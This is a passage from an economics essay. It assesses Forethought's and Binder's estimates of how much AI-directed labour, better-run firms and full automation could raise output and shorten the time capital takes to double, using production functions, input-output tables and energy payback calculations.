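gain = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of GDP that now goes to the tasks AI takes over, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that thinking work accounts for a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, making that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by only 18 per cent, because everything that needs hands or machines would take as long as before.

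The result depends heavily on σ. GDP rises by 50 per cent if σ is 0.5 and more than triples if it is 0.75. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 as their main assumption in January 2026 and 0.3 in March. As evidence that σ is less than 1, they note that computers' share of income fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent in recent years, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

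This calculation leaves out most of what AI direction is supposed to do, so it doesn't refute Forethought's estimate. It assumes that no office workers move to manual jobs and that manual workers become no more productive. To include both changes, suppose that thinking work, manual work and equipment each account for a third of GDP, and that thinking work becomes free, effective manual labour quadruples and equipment yields no more than it does today. Output then rises to 2.4 times its current level if σ is 0.5, and to 1.6 times if σ is 0.3.

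In both cases, equipment has become the main limit on output. With σ at 0.5, output could never exceed three times today's level unless the equipment yielded more. The firm factor is therefore the most important of the three, because only it covers getting more out of machines. It also has the widest range of estimates.

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly dispute how quickly AI will remove the weak links. In the pair's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) contrasts this with its author's forecast of at least 30 per cent, which assumes earlier automation. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model by Davidson and colleagues allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. But Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth can speed up only once machines have taken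 over the vast majority of weak links. In the stage of AI-directed labour, humans still do most of the physical tasks that are weak links.

### From half a per cent to a tenfold rise

The best-known low forecast is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American TFP by about half a per cent in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. He judged that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks and would be profitable to use in about a quarter of those, or just under 5 per cent of all tasks. Savings on labour averaged 27 per cent, or about 15 per cent of a task's total cost once equipment is included. Multiplying the two gives about 0.7 per cent, which Acemoglu lowered to about 0.55 per cent because the early studies had tested AI on relatively easy tasks.

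Other economists have reached much higher figures with the same method. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's calculation with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used different inputs and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, or roughly 7 per cent over a decade. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also applied the method, to a wider range of occupations.

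Acemoglu was still citing 0.55 per cent in June 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. The estimate's inputs now look out of date because they came from experiments with early chatbots, before coding agents could complete whole pieces of work. It also mainly covered tasks that people do at a computer, so it left out almost everything that AI-directed labour would change.

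The same formula gives a large gain with different inputs. If AI direction doubled the output of every worker, it would halve labour costs. Labour accounts for 60 per cent of all costs, so total costs would fall by 30 per cent, and the same spending would buy about 1.4 times as much. This is close to the factor of 1.5 from the production function. Acemoglu and Forethought therefore disagree much less about the arithmetic than about how many tasks AI will change and by how much.

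So far, the national figures look closer to Acemoglu's forecast. In a survey of executives that the economist Nick Bloom presented at Princeton (2026), 91 per cent reported no effect of AI on productivity over the previous three years, but only 39 per cent expected none over the next three. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) also judge, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that the effect on national productivity has been small. But most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so these results can't show what intensive use would achieve.

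Even economists who expect very rapid progress in AI forecast much less than a tenfold rise in output. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI, but consider growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. That would make the economy about 1.5 to 2.1 times as large as it is now, including the growth it would have had without AI. A tenfold rise over 15 years would need growth of almost 17 per cent a year.

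### Why the total could be larger

The factors for workers and firms are based on matching today's best, or only slightly exceeding it. An AI that combined the methods of many excellent workers could take people beyond that level. But with equipment fixed, raising the worker factor from 2 to 3 increases output by only about 28 per cent, because the faster workers share the same machines.

AI could raise output further by going beyond what today's best firms do. Firm comparisons show what one company gains when its suppliers and customers stay as they are. AI could plan a whole supply chain together, so that a mill rolls the steel a factory needs that week and fewer machines stand idle for lack of parts. Some central coordination of this kind may have helped the AI agents that beat student teams in the Beer Game. Real firms would have to share data with companies they bargain with, and competition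 law might stop rivals from planning together. But coordination could make better use of scarce steel without new furnaces.

Gains could be larger in poor countries, where workers and firms are further from the best, and this would raise the world total. As an illustration, if AI direction raised output fourfold in countries that produce half of world output and eightfold in the rest, world output would rise sixfold. However, workers in poor countries have less equipment each, so they would reach the limit on machines sooner.

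### Three combinations

In the low case below, workers in simple jobs rise to the 90th percentile, good management practices spread, and the manual workforce grows by the 11 per cent that the survey answers imply. In the middle case, workers rise almost to the level of the best worker in several hundred, the firm factor is 1.7, less a quarter for overlap, and the manual workforce grows by 50 per cent. The high case uses Forethought's own factors and puts all the extra workers on extra shifts, which would be impossible in industries that already run day and night.

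Except for those extra shifts, each case uses the production function in which labour earns 60 per cent of income. None includes new equipment or gains from coordinating whole supply chains.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of each worker | 1.2x | 1.5x | 2x |
| Number of manual workers | 1.1x | 1.5x | 2x |
| Better-run firms, after any overlap | 1.2x | 1.5x | 3x |
| Hours that equipment runs | Same | Same | Doubled |
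| Simple product of the three factors | 1.6x | 3.4x | 12x |
| Output with today's equipment | 1.4x | 2.4x | 9x |
| Output without the extra workers or shifts | 1.3x | 1.9x | 4.5x |

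## How would the gains change the time capital takes to double?

Better direction by AI might cut the time that automated capital takes to double by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.4, compared with Forethought's estimate of 2 to 4. The cut is smaller than the rise in output because new factories take time to build however well they run afterwards, and because many of the measured gains save labour without getting more out of machines.

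### When machines can build the workforce

If a car company doubled its presses and assembly lines today, it would have to find about twice as many people to operate them. It could hire them from other firms, but a whole country can't. Binder points out that building many more factories today would be useless because nobody would be available to staff them.

Robots that can do all physical work would remove this limit, since a factory could make both the presses and the robots that operate them. The growth rate would then depend on how fast capital can produce more capital. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production in this way would dramatically raise the growth rate even if people still did all the research.

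Direction by AI raises output once when the workers are human, but when they are robots it also shortens the time before each new set of factories is ready.

### Two years from national accounts

Forethought's preferred method divides the value of a factory's buildings and machines by what the factory produces in a year. American manufacturing as a whole added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so its capital would double in just over two years. (Forethought's note prints both figures as billions, but the ratio is the same.)

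Forethought then adjusts this figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but Forethought considers this a small problem because companies have built very ambitious ones faster. The calculation also leaves out human labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing capital. Robots would probably cost less than people and could work through the night, and Forethought expects the gain from longer hours to outweigh the robots' cost.

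The last adjustment is for better direction. Forethought thinks very capable AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4, to between six months and a year. More productive workers (2x) and better-run firms (3x) would together give a factor of 6, but Forethought calls that combined figure "aggressive" in a footnote because new factories are hard to build quickly. It doesn't show how it got from 6 to its range of 2 to 4.

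The national figures are only a rough guide to how fast capital could copy itself. American manufacturing includes breweries and drug companies, and a drug company's high value added may come more from its patents than from its machines. Manufacturers also depend on mines and power stations, whose capital isn't included in the $5.4 trillion. Input–output calculations, which follow the whole supply chain, handle both problems better.

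### How soon a robot pays for itself

In its second method, Forethought estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back the cost of building it. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would do six times as much work, because it would work day and night (3x) and AI would direct it better than the average worker (2x). Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, and a robot that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

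The factor of 2 for direction comes from counts of academics' journal articles, which are a poor guide to manual work. Without that factor, the robot would need ten months to pay for itself. The robot's price matters as much. Binder assumes that the robot costs $30,000 and that labour is worth $30 an hour, and gets a payback time of six weeks.

But an economy can't double nearly as fast as a robot can pay for itself, because robots need factories to work in. The $100,000 covers only the use of existing factory space. If the number of robots doubled every year, the factories would have to double too. Owners who now spread the cost of a factory over ten years would have to recover it in one, so this part of a robot's cost would rise tenfold. Building faster also costs more. To double their capital in five months, firms would need to build new factories in weeks, rather than the one to two years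 it takes now.

Forethought thinks these problems become manageable at a doubling time of about two years, so it raises its estimate from five months to between one and two years. It then lowers the estimate because AI could replace the human thinking that goes into making robots. If that thinking is half the cost, the doubling time falls to about a year or less.

Another problem is that the $40,000 wage reflects a world where workers are scarce. The first thousand robots could take over jobs at existing machines, but the hundred-millionth might have no machine to operate, and its work would be worth much less until someone built one.

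Forethought gives this method less weight than the first. It also reports the result inconsistently, giving an initial doubling time of about a year in one place and "a few years" in another. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years, but their makers could draw steel, workers and electricity from the rest of the economy. The whole stock of capital can't grow that way for long, because there is nothing outside it to draw on.

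### An equation for the doubling time

The first method leaves out wear and the fact that new capital starts producing before the old stock has doubled. A simple equation can include both. It needs three quantities:

- *A* is capital productivity, the value that each dollar of capital adds in a year. For American manufacturing it is 2.6 ÷ 5.4, or about 0.48.
- *d* is depreciation, the share of capital that wears out each year. The examples below assume 0.07, or 7 per cent.
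- *m* is the number of times as much that the same capital produces under AI direction. With no improvement, *m* is 1.

Each dollar of capital produces *mA* dollars of new capital a year and loses *d* dollars to wear. If the owners reinvest everything, the capital stock grows at the rate:

g = mA − d

A stock that grows continuously at rate *g* doubles in 0.693 ÷ g years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. With no improvement, *g* is 0.48 − 0.07 = 0.41, and capital doubles in 1.7 years. If *m* is 6, *g* rises to 2.81 and capital doubles in three months.

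The doubling time falls by a factor of nearly seven, because output rises sixfold while wear stays the same. Wear does stay roughly the same for buildings, which weather at about the same rate however much work goes on inside. But machines with moving parts wear faster the more they run, as Binder notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on the growth of automated economies. This extra wear has little effect on the doubling time. If *m* were 2 and all wear doubled as well, capital would double in ten months instead of nine.

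### Adding the time it takes to build

A three-month doubling time is unrealistic because the equation assumes that a factory starts work the moment someone pays for it. A commenter on Forethought's post objected that a new mine takes more than four years to plan and build. Davidson replied that a long construction time doesn't set a minimum for the doubling time. If mines took three years to build, the economy could still double every year, as long as it started enough mines for an economy eight times as large.

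Davidson is right, but starting so many mines is expensive. Today's economy would have to pay for mines on a scale that suits a much larger one. In general, if capital takes *T* years to become useful, the output that pays for it comes from an economy that is smaller by a factor of exp(−gT), where exp is the exponential function. The equation becomes:

g = mA × exp(−gT) − d

Now *g* is on both sides, so the equation is easiest to solve by trial. With no improvement and a lag of one year, 0.29 works, because 0.48 × exp(−0.29) − 0.07 is about 0.29. Capital then doubles in 2.4 years instead of 1.7.

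The table shows the doubling time, in years, for different gains and lags.

| Output from the same capital (*m*) | No lag | Six-month lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 2x | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 3x | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 4x | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 6x | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Cut in doubling time from a 6x gain | 6.9x | 4.1x | 3.4x |

With a one-year lag, producing six times as much from the same capital cuts the doubling time only 3.4-fold. Forethought was therefore right not to use the full 6x, and the top of its range is about right for a gain of this size.

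Each further gain also helps less than the last. A lag much shorter than the doubling time makes little difference. When the two are about equal, growth depends mostly on the lag, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that capital productivity then affects growth only through its logarithm. With a one-year lag, capital would have to become about 95 times as productive to double in three months.

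A lag of six months is probably more realistic than a year. The lag is about half the construction time, because a builder pays for the foundations at the start and for the last machines just before opening. Most factories take one to two years to build, which implies a lag of six to twelve months. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which implies a lag of less than three months. Equipment can arrive within weeks, though specialised machines sometimes take more than a year.

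AI could also shorten the lag, by ordering parts earlier or keeping crews from waiting for each other. A shorter lag becomes more valuable as capital becomes more productive. With no other improvement, cutting the lag from a year to six months shortens the doubling time only from 2.4 to 2.1 years. If AI has already quadrupled capital productivity (*m* = 4), the same cut shortens the doubling time as much as raising *m* to 6.8 would.

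Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, added a construction lag to an AK model, in which output is proportional to capital. He proved that the economy has only one path of steady growth and approaches it in waves. *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) explains that the waves arise because uneven investment in the past makes the capital stock uneven later. For example, if investors rushed to order robot factories in one year, the factories would open together and could pay for another rush. The doubling times in the table describe steady growth, so the first few doublings could be faster or slower.

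### Saving a wage or speeding up a lathe

A more serious objection to Forethought's range is that much of the sixfold gain may not be a gain in capital productivity. If two people look after a lathe that makes ten shafts an hour, and AI direction lets one of them do the job alone, output per worker doubles. But the lathe still makes ten shafts an hour, so the factory takes as long as before to produce enough shafts to pay for another lathe.

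When robots do the work, saving labour saves some capital, because the factory needs fewer robots. But according to Binder, robots and computer chips would be only a small part of an automated economy's output. If robots made up a tenth of a factory's capital and each became twice as productive, the factory could do without half of them. It would then need 5 per cent less capital for the same output, so *m* would be only about 1.05.

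Faster work matters much more if machines have to wait for it. A crane on a building site may stand idle while the crew fixes a beam, so a crew that works twice as fast could get more lifts out of the same crane. But if robots are cheap, the builder could use more of them to fix the beam. The cheaper labour becomes, the less often a machine should have to wait for it, even without better direction.

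The table sorts some typical improvements by what they do for the doubling time.

| Improvement | Effect on the growth of capital |
|---|---|
| Less downtime | Raises *m*, because each machine produces for more hours |
| Fewer defects | Raises *m*, because less machine time goes into scrap |
| Less stock | Frees materials once, and each new factory needs less stock to start |
| Faster building | Shortens the lag *T* |
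| Fewer workers per machine | Saves robots, which are a small part of capital |
| Lower wages | None once robots have replaced the workers |

Reducing defects can raise capital productivity by a larger percentage than it raises the output of good parts. Suppose a workshop buys $45 of steel, makes parts worth $100 and scraps a tenth of them. It sells $90 of parts and adds $45 of value. If AI halves the scrap, the workshop sells $95 of parts and adds $50 of value. Capital productivity rises by 11 per cent, although the output of good parts rises by only about 6 per cent.

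Less downtime is probably the largest of these gains, but Forethought may have counted part of it twice. Its first method already uses night work to offset the cost of robots. If the best firms are ahead partly because they run their machines longer, the factor for better-run firms includes some of the same hours.

Much of the Indian weaving plants' estimated 35 per cent gain in output per worker came from having fewer people per loom, which would hardly speed up the growth of automated capital. The best guide to *m* is the 9 per cent rise in their cloth output in the first year. With a six-month lag, a gain of that size would shorten the doubling time from 2.1 years to 1.9.

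### How much of the sixfold gain remains

The factor of 2 for workers comes from people who did the same job with similar equipment. For the reasons above, most of it would probably not raise *m* in an automated factory. The factor of 3 for firms is more relevant, but the highest figures behind it measure output per hour, which is a poor guide to output per machine.

Total factor productivity is a better starting point. On the narrowest measured spread, a firm two standard deviations above average is 1.66 times as productive as the average firm. If firms can't save materials, it is about 2.8 times as productive with the same workers and machines.

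Even the gap between plants may consist partly of labour saving, but nobody has directly measured how much. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes an even split between better use of labour and better use of everything, based on research into how firms' productivity has changed over time. It also assumes that AI could close only about a third of the gap, because the rest reflects things such as prices, location and errors in the data.

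The table applies these assumptions to the 1.66-fold gap, with a six-month lag.

| What AI direction achieves | *m* | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 1 | 2.1 years |
| Closes a third of the gap, and half of that helps capital | 1.2 | 1.8 years |
| Closes the whole gap, and half of that helps capital | 1.7 | 1.3 years |
| Closes the whole gap, and all of that helps capital | 2.8 | 0.9 years |
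| Forethought's factors for workers and firms | 6 | 0.5 years |

In the three middle rows, the doubling time shortens by factors of about 1.2, 1.6 and 2.4. Only the most favourable row reaches Forethought's range. Automated capital might still double in about a year, but only if better direction delivered nearly all the gain that the gap between firms allows.

AI could exceed these figures by saving capital in ways that today's best firms have had little reason to try. Where wages are high and loans are cheap, engineers often gain more by replacing workers than by using fewer machines. Binder gives the example of a steel mill in 1947 that employed fifty people but needed less equipment per tonne than a 2017 mill with five. An AI that designed factories for a world with cheap labour and scarce capital might partly reverse this shift towards more capital per tonne, but we can't tell how far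 by comparing present-day firms.

Jones and Tonetti give another reason to expect savings. They estimate that, within individual tasks, capital productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity. An industry can still end up using more capital for each unit of output, because machines also take over tasks that people used to do. But most of the improvement in capital productivity probably came from better machines, which the estimate for AI direction excludes.

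### When people consume part of the output

All these doubling times assume that the owners turn the whole output into new capital. In practice, people want houses, food and holidays. If the owners reinvest a share *s* of the value added, including what they spend on repairs and replacements, the equation without a lag becomes:

g = s × mA − d

Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, according to Binder, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Davidson acknowledged that Forethought's estimate assumes full reinvestment, and thought doublings would take about five times as long if people kept consuming 80 per cent of output. Wear makes the slowdown much larger. With *s* at 0.2 and *m* at 1, the economy spends $9.60 on capital each year for every $100 of capital it has, and $7 of that replaces what wore out. The capital stock grows by 2.6 per cent a year and takes 27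 years to double, 16 times as long as with full reinvestment.

Better direction shortens the doubling time especially when owners reinvest little, because investment has to replace worn-out capital before it can add to the total. If *m* rises to 2 and owners still reinvest a fifth, the doubling time falls from 27 years to less than six. With full reinvestment, the same improvement only cuts it from 1.7 years to 0.8.

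The owners of automated factories would have strong reasons to reinvest more than a fifth of their output. Binder expects countries and companies to put most of their output into growth, because any that didn't would soon fall behind their rivals. If they reinvested half and capital productivity doubled, capital would grow as fast as if they reinvested everything and productivity stayed the same. A government could instead spend the gains from better direction on housing or health care, and then the doubling time might not fall at all.

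### Factories without people

The gaps between firms were measured in factories with human workers, and some of them would disappear in an automated factory before AI improved anything. Management surveys cover bonuses and promotions, which robots don't need. Some well-run firms are ahead because they attract better workers, but robots running the same software would be equally skilled. A plant may also produce a lot per machine because it employs many people to load and repair its machines. Robots doing that work would count as capital, so the plant would lose part of its lead.

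The starting figure of 0.48 for capital productivity would change too, because it includes the cost of offices, canteens and car parks. An automated factory could do without most of these, so its capital would grow faster even if AI managed it no better than an average manager. Counting that saving as a gain from better direction would exaggerate the gain.

On the other hand, robots may be easier to improve than people. The support agents who received AI suggestions followed only 38 per cent of them, and the Indian plants dropped some of their new routines when managers left. A robot would follow a better method every time, and the AI could send the method to every other factory on the same day. AI might therefore close a larger share of the gap in an automated factory than experiments with human workers suggest, even though the gap would be smaller.

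## What do input–output calculations say about the speed limit?

Input–output calculations suggest that a fully automated economy using today's production methods could double in about a year at best. Saving labour would hardly speed this up if robots were cheap to build. Running machines for more of the week would speed it up much more. Bringing average plants closer to the best would probably shorten the doubling time by only about a tenth.

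An input–output table records what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. The simple growth equation treats all capital as the same, but an input–output table shows that steel mills need machines and machine factories need steel, so neither can grow for long without the other.

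### Steel and machines

A simple example is an economy that makes only steel and machines. In a year, one machine can make either four tonnes of steel or one new machine, and each new machine contains two tonnes of steel. A tenth of the machines wear out every year. Labour is free, and the owners reinvest everything.

Suppose the economy has 300 machines and uses half of them to make steel and half to build new machines. The first 150 produce 600 tonnes of steel, but the other 150 can use only 300 tonnes, so half the steel goes unused. The economy gains 150 machines and loses 30 to wear, so its stock of machines grows by 40 per cent.

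The economy would grow faster with only 100 machines making steel. They would produce 400 tonnes, exactly enough for the other 200 machines to build 200 new ones. After wear, it would gain 170 machines, a growth rate of 0.57 a year. If even fewer machines made steel, the machine builders would run short of it. So 0.57 is this economy's *maximum growth rate*, the fastest it can expand with these methods if it reinvests everything. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this rate for any number of products.

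Now suppose labour isn't free, and each machine needs a robot that costs a twentieth as much. The table shows how several improvements would change the growth rate.

| Economy | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| One robot per machine | 0.53 | 1.30 |
| Each robot looks after two machines | 0.55 | 1.26 |
| Labour is free | 0.57 | 1.22 |
| One robot per machine, half as much steel in each new machine | 0.66 | 1.05 |
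| One robot per machine, every machine runs twice as many hours | 1.17 | 0.59 |

Doubling the productivity of robots shortens the doubling time by only about two weeks, while doubling the hours that machines run cuts it by more than half.

With hundreds of industries, the calculation has to balance every product at once:

output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out capital + *g* × capital in use

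Here *g* is the growth rate, and the last term is the new capital that industries need to expand at that rate. Only one value of *g* lets all the products balance and every industry grow at the same pace. That value is the maximum growth rate, and the solution also gives the best size for each industry.

### Four hundred industries

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applies this method to about 400 American industries. The first part of the series combines the government's input–output tables for 2017 with figures for the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out. It also includes the roads, water systems and public power plants that industry relies on, which raises total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

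With free labour and present working hours, the maximum growth rate is 0.61 a year. It falls to 0.56 when Binder includes the cost of labour, assuming that a robot body costs $30,000 and that one server, at about $425,000 including its share of the data centre, can do the mental work of more than a hundred workers.

| How fully plants run | Free labour | Robots and computing priced in | Robots and computing cost ten times as much |
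|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity within present shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Around the clock, with realistic downtime | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

At a growth rate of 0.56 a year, the economy doubles in about 15 months. Making labour free would shorten that by only five weeks, while running plants around the clock would shorten it by more than four months.

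Labour matters so little because the fastest-growing economy would consist mostly of heavy industry. Machinery would rise from 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, and construction from 5 per cent to nearly 20. Robot manufacturing would make up only 1.4 per cent and data centres 0.5 per cent.

This caps Forethought's factor for workers once the workers are cheap robots. Even an economy that needed no robots or computing could grow at only 0.61, so the gain would be less than 9 per cent unless faster work also let machines produce more.

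Directing robots better could raise growth more if robots are expensive. In the series, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips cuts the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.33 and lengthens the doubling time to 2.1 years, although Binder later wrote that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the first automated factories might be closer to this high-cost case. A rough interpolation suggests that halving the robots and computing needed for each job would then shorten the doubling time from 2.1 years to about 1.6. Directing robots well could therefore matter a lot at first and much less once they are cheap.

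These results don't depend much on the choice of country. With coarser tables, which tend to give lower rates, the rate with free labour averages 0.54 across 16 rich countries, the same as in the United States. It ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France.

### How much longer could machines run?

Construction crews work about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. Factory hours vary widely. Binder used a survey in which the Census Bureau asks plants how much they could produce in normal conditions and in a national emergency. The emergency figures allow for maintenance, tool changes and cooling.

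Most of the gain from longer hours would not come from better direction. Robots can work at night even if an AI directs them badly. Some machines stand idle during staffed hours because the firm lacks orders, but orders would be plentiful in an economy growing this fast.

Better direction could instead reduce the remaining downtime in plants that already run around the clock. An AI might replace a bearing before it fails, or have the next tool ready when a job ends. If it eliminated all downtime, growth would rise from 0.79 to 1.26, and the doubling time would fall by a factor of 1.6. No real plant could achieve that, because furnaces need repairs and cutting tools wear out. *The AI Industrial Explosion* places an automated economy's growth between these two figures.

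Both figures leave out several factors that slow growth. When Binder allows for construction lags, poorer ores and a more expensive energy supply, the rates fall to 0.59 and 0.95, or doubling times of 14 and nine months. If all wear increased in proportion to output, the rate would fall by about another 0.025 with around-the-clock operation and 0.09 with no downtime.

### Bringing average plants closer to the best

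The third part of Binder's series estimates how much faster the economy could grow if AI ran every plant better. This is the closest published test of Forethought's claim that better direction could shorten the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4.

Binder starts with the official TFP figures for American factories. In a typical industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 40 to 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average plant, with larger plants weighted more heavily.

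Binder counts only the third of this gap that Bloom and colleagues linked to management, research, information technology and skills. That leaves an improvement of about 12 per cent in a typical manufacturing industry. Binder assumes 10 per cent for mines, power stations, builders and other industries outside manufacturing.

Binder splits the improvement evenly between saving labour alone and saving every input, so each unit of manufacturing output then needs about 6 per cent less of every input, with a further cut in labour.

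Binder calls the resulting increase in growth "modest" and attributes most of it to the half that saves all inputs. In the two-product economy, if steel mills and machine builders both need 6 per cent less of everything, the maximum growth rate rises from 0.57 to 0.62. The rate rises by more than 6 per cent because the economy saves steel as well as machines. If industries used up half of their output as materials for each other, as they might in a real economy, the rate would rise by about 13 per cent. Closing the plant gap this far would therefore cut the doubling time by roughly a tenth.

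In Binder's results, closing the plant gap, building cheaper capital and replacing some machinery with cheap labour together raise the growth rate from 0.88 to 1.28, a factor of 1.45. Closing the plant gap accounts for only part of that increase, so its effect is well below Forethought's factor of 2 to 4.

These assumptions could be too cautious. AI might learn to reproduce the unexplained part of the best plants' lead, and it might save more capital than labour. But even if AI closed the entire gap to the 90th percentile, and the whole improvement saved every input, growth in the two simple economies above would rise by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9, still just below Forethought's range. Reaching that range would require average plants to overtake those at the 90th percentile.

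### Counting the same hours twice

The gains from longer hours and from better-run plants partly overlap. Official TFP figures count a plant's machines by their value, whether they run for 40 hours a week or 80. A plant that adds a night shift therefore looks more productive, even if nobody works any better.

Suppose materials make up 50 per cent of a plant's costs, labour 30 per cent and capital 20 per cent. If the plant runs its machines for twice as many hours, its output, labour and materials double but its capital stays the same. Its measured TFP rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15 per cent. That is more than the 12 per cent improvement Binder expects from better direction in a typical industry.

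Binder's third part assumes that all plants already run around the clock, then adds the improvement from closing the plant gap. If the best plants are ahead partly because they run for longer, this counts some of the improvement twice. Counting only a third of the gap reduces the problem but may not remove it, because well-managed plants probably keep their machines running longer. In the Indian weaving experiment, for example, looms stood idle less once workers serviced them regularly.

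The overlap hardly changes Binder's totals because the plant gap contributes little to them. It matters more for Forethought's estimate, which relies on a much larger gain from better-run firms.

### Throwing out the offices

Other changes could speed up growth more than copying the best plants. Binder thinks one of the surest is to remove offices, payroll departments and everything else that exists only because people work in production. Binder also assumes that vehicles without driver's cabs and factories without locker rooms would cost 10 per cent less.

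Capital could also be much less durable. Machines that last 30 years make sense when interest rates are low and the economy grows slowly. If the economy doubled every year, it would be about a billion times as large after 30 years, so the machine's output in its last years would be tiny by comparison. It would make more sense to build a cheaper machine that wore out sooner.

Production methods could change too. Robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of present wages, so firms would have reason to use more labour and less machinery. Binder estimated this effect with a standard economic formula, then checked whether an economy using older American production methods would grow faster. A computer program chose the best method for each of 97 products from input–output tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. For many heavy industries, it chose the oldest methods,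 which need less capital.

The table compares these changes. All the figures assume that plants run around the clock and that AI has cut construction lags to the shortest anyone has demonstrated.

| Change | Growth rate | Cut in doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.68 | |
| Remove capital and services that exist only for people | 0.88 | 1.3x |
| Also close the plant gap, use shorter-lived capital and shift towards cheap labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | 1.9x to 2.1x |
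| Use the best methods since 1947 instead of the cheap-labour formula | 1.69 to 1.84 | 2.5x to 2.7x |

Binder's central estimate is that an automated economy could grow at a rate between 1 and 2 per year, doubling every four to eight months. Forethought estimates a doubling time of six months to a year. The two estimates are fairly close, but Binder's gains come mostly from rebuilding the economy for robots, and Forethought's from directing the work better.

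If directing production includes redesigning factories, an AI that directs production better might well halve the doubling time. But the gap between today's average and best firms would no longer be evidence for the gain, because today's best firms also have offices and durable machines.

The larger totals are also less certain. The limits on how cheaply each type of capital could be built are guesses by the AI model Claude, not measurements. The comparison with 1947 is hard for products that have changed a lot, and the results rise as Binder includes more of them. When Binder uses only the products that are easiest to compare and removes human facilities, the rate is 1.12, or a doubling time of about seven months.

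### The first doubling is the slowest

A maximum growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine factories. The second part of Binder's series estimates how long it would take to reach the right mix.

A simple calculation shows why it takes years. Suppose investors put a share *f* of the economy's yearly output into a new automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate *g*. If capital is worth *k* times yearly output, the time until the automated sector is as large as the original economy is:

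t = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + g × k ÷ f)

With *g* at 0.6, *k* at 3 and *f* at 13 per cent (about the share of American output that now goes into physical capital), this takes 4.5 years. If investors put in only 0.1 per cent, it takes 12.5 years. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 less than triples the time because the new sector generates most of its own growth.

Binder's full model covers 71 industries and keeps people's consumption at or above its present level. It uses energy output as a guide to the size of the whole economy, because every industry needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital to build. Energy output takes much longer to double than machinery output, which can double within months because the industry is small today and the economy can quickly direct more resources to it.

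With full reinvestment, no construction lag and present working hours, energy output first doubles after 4.3 years. Running plants around the clock cuts this to 2.4 years. If plants run around the clock but only half of output is reinvested and construction lags by six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. Across the combinations Binder considers most plausible, the first doubling takes about four to five years.

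Reinvesting more than about 70 per cent of output does little to speed this up, because the industries that build capital can't expand any faster. Converting existing buildings saves a few months at most, because people still need most of them and much of the surplus is housing, which is of little use for making machines.

Better direction could matter more in this period than the maximum growth rate suggests. Human workers would still staff many plants, and robots would be scarce. An AI that kept existing power stations and machine factories running for longer would add capacity without new buildings. But the model assumes full automation from the start, so it can't show how much AI-directed people would speed up the transition to it.

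### How soon a power plant repays its energy

Energy also limits growth in the long run. The *energy payback time* is how long a power source takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, its energy payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than 1 ÷ 10, or 0.1, a day, even if nothing else limits its growth.

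A commenter on Forethought's post argued that, because of this limit, the post's shortest doubling times might be too optimistic for a factory that runs on solar power. The objection is strong for today's panels. In the fourth part of the series, Binder calculates that solar power takes about 1.6 years to reproduce itself, including its supply chain. That limits growth to 0.64 a year, a doubling time of 13 months. For the whole economy, the limit is 0.48 a year, a doubling time of about 17 months, even with plants running around the clock and no human facilities.

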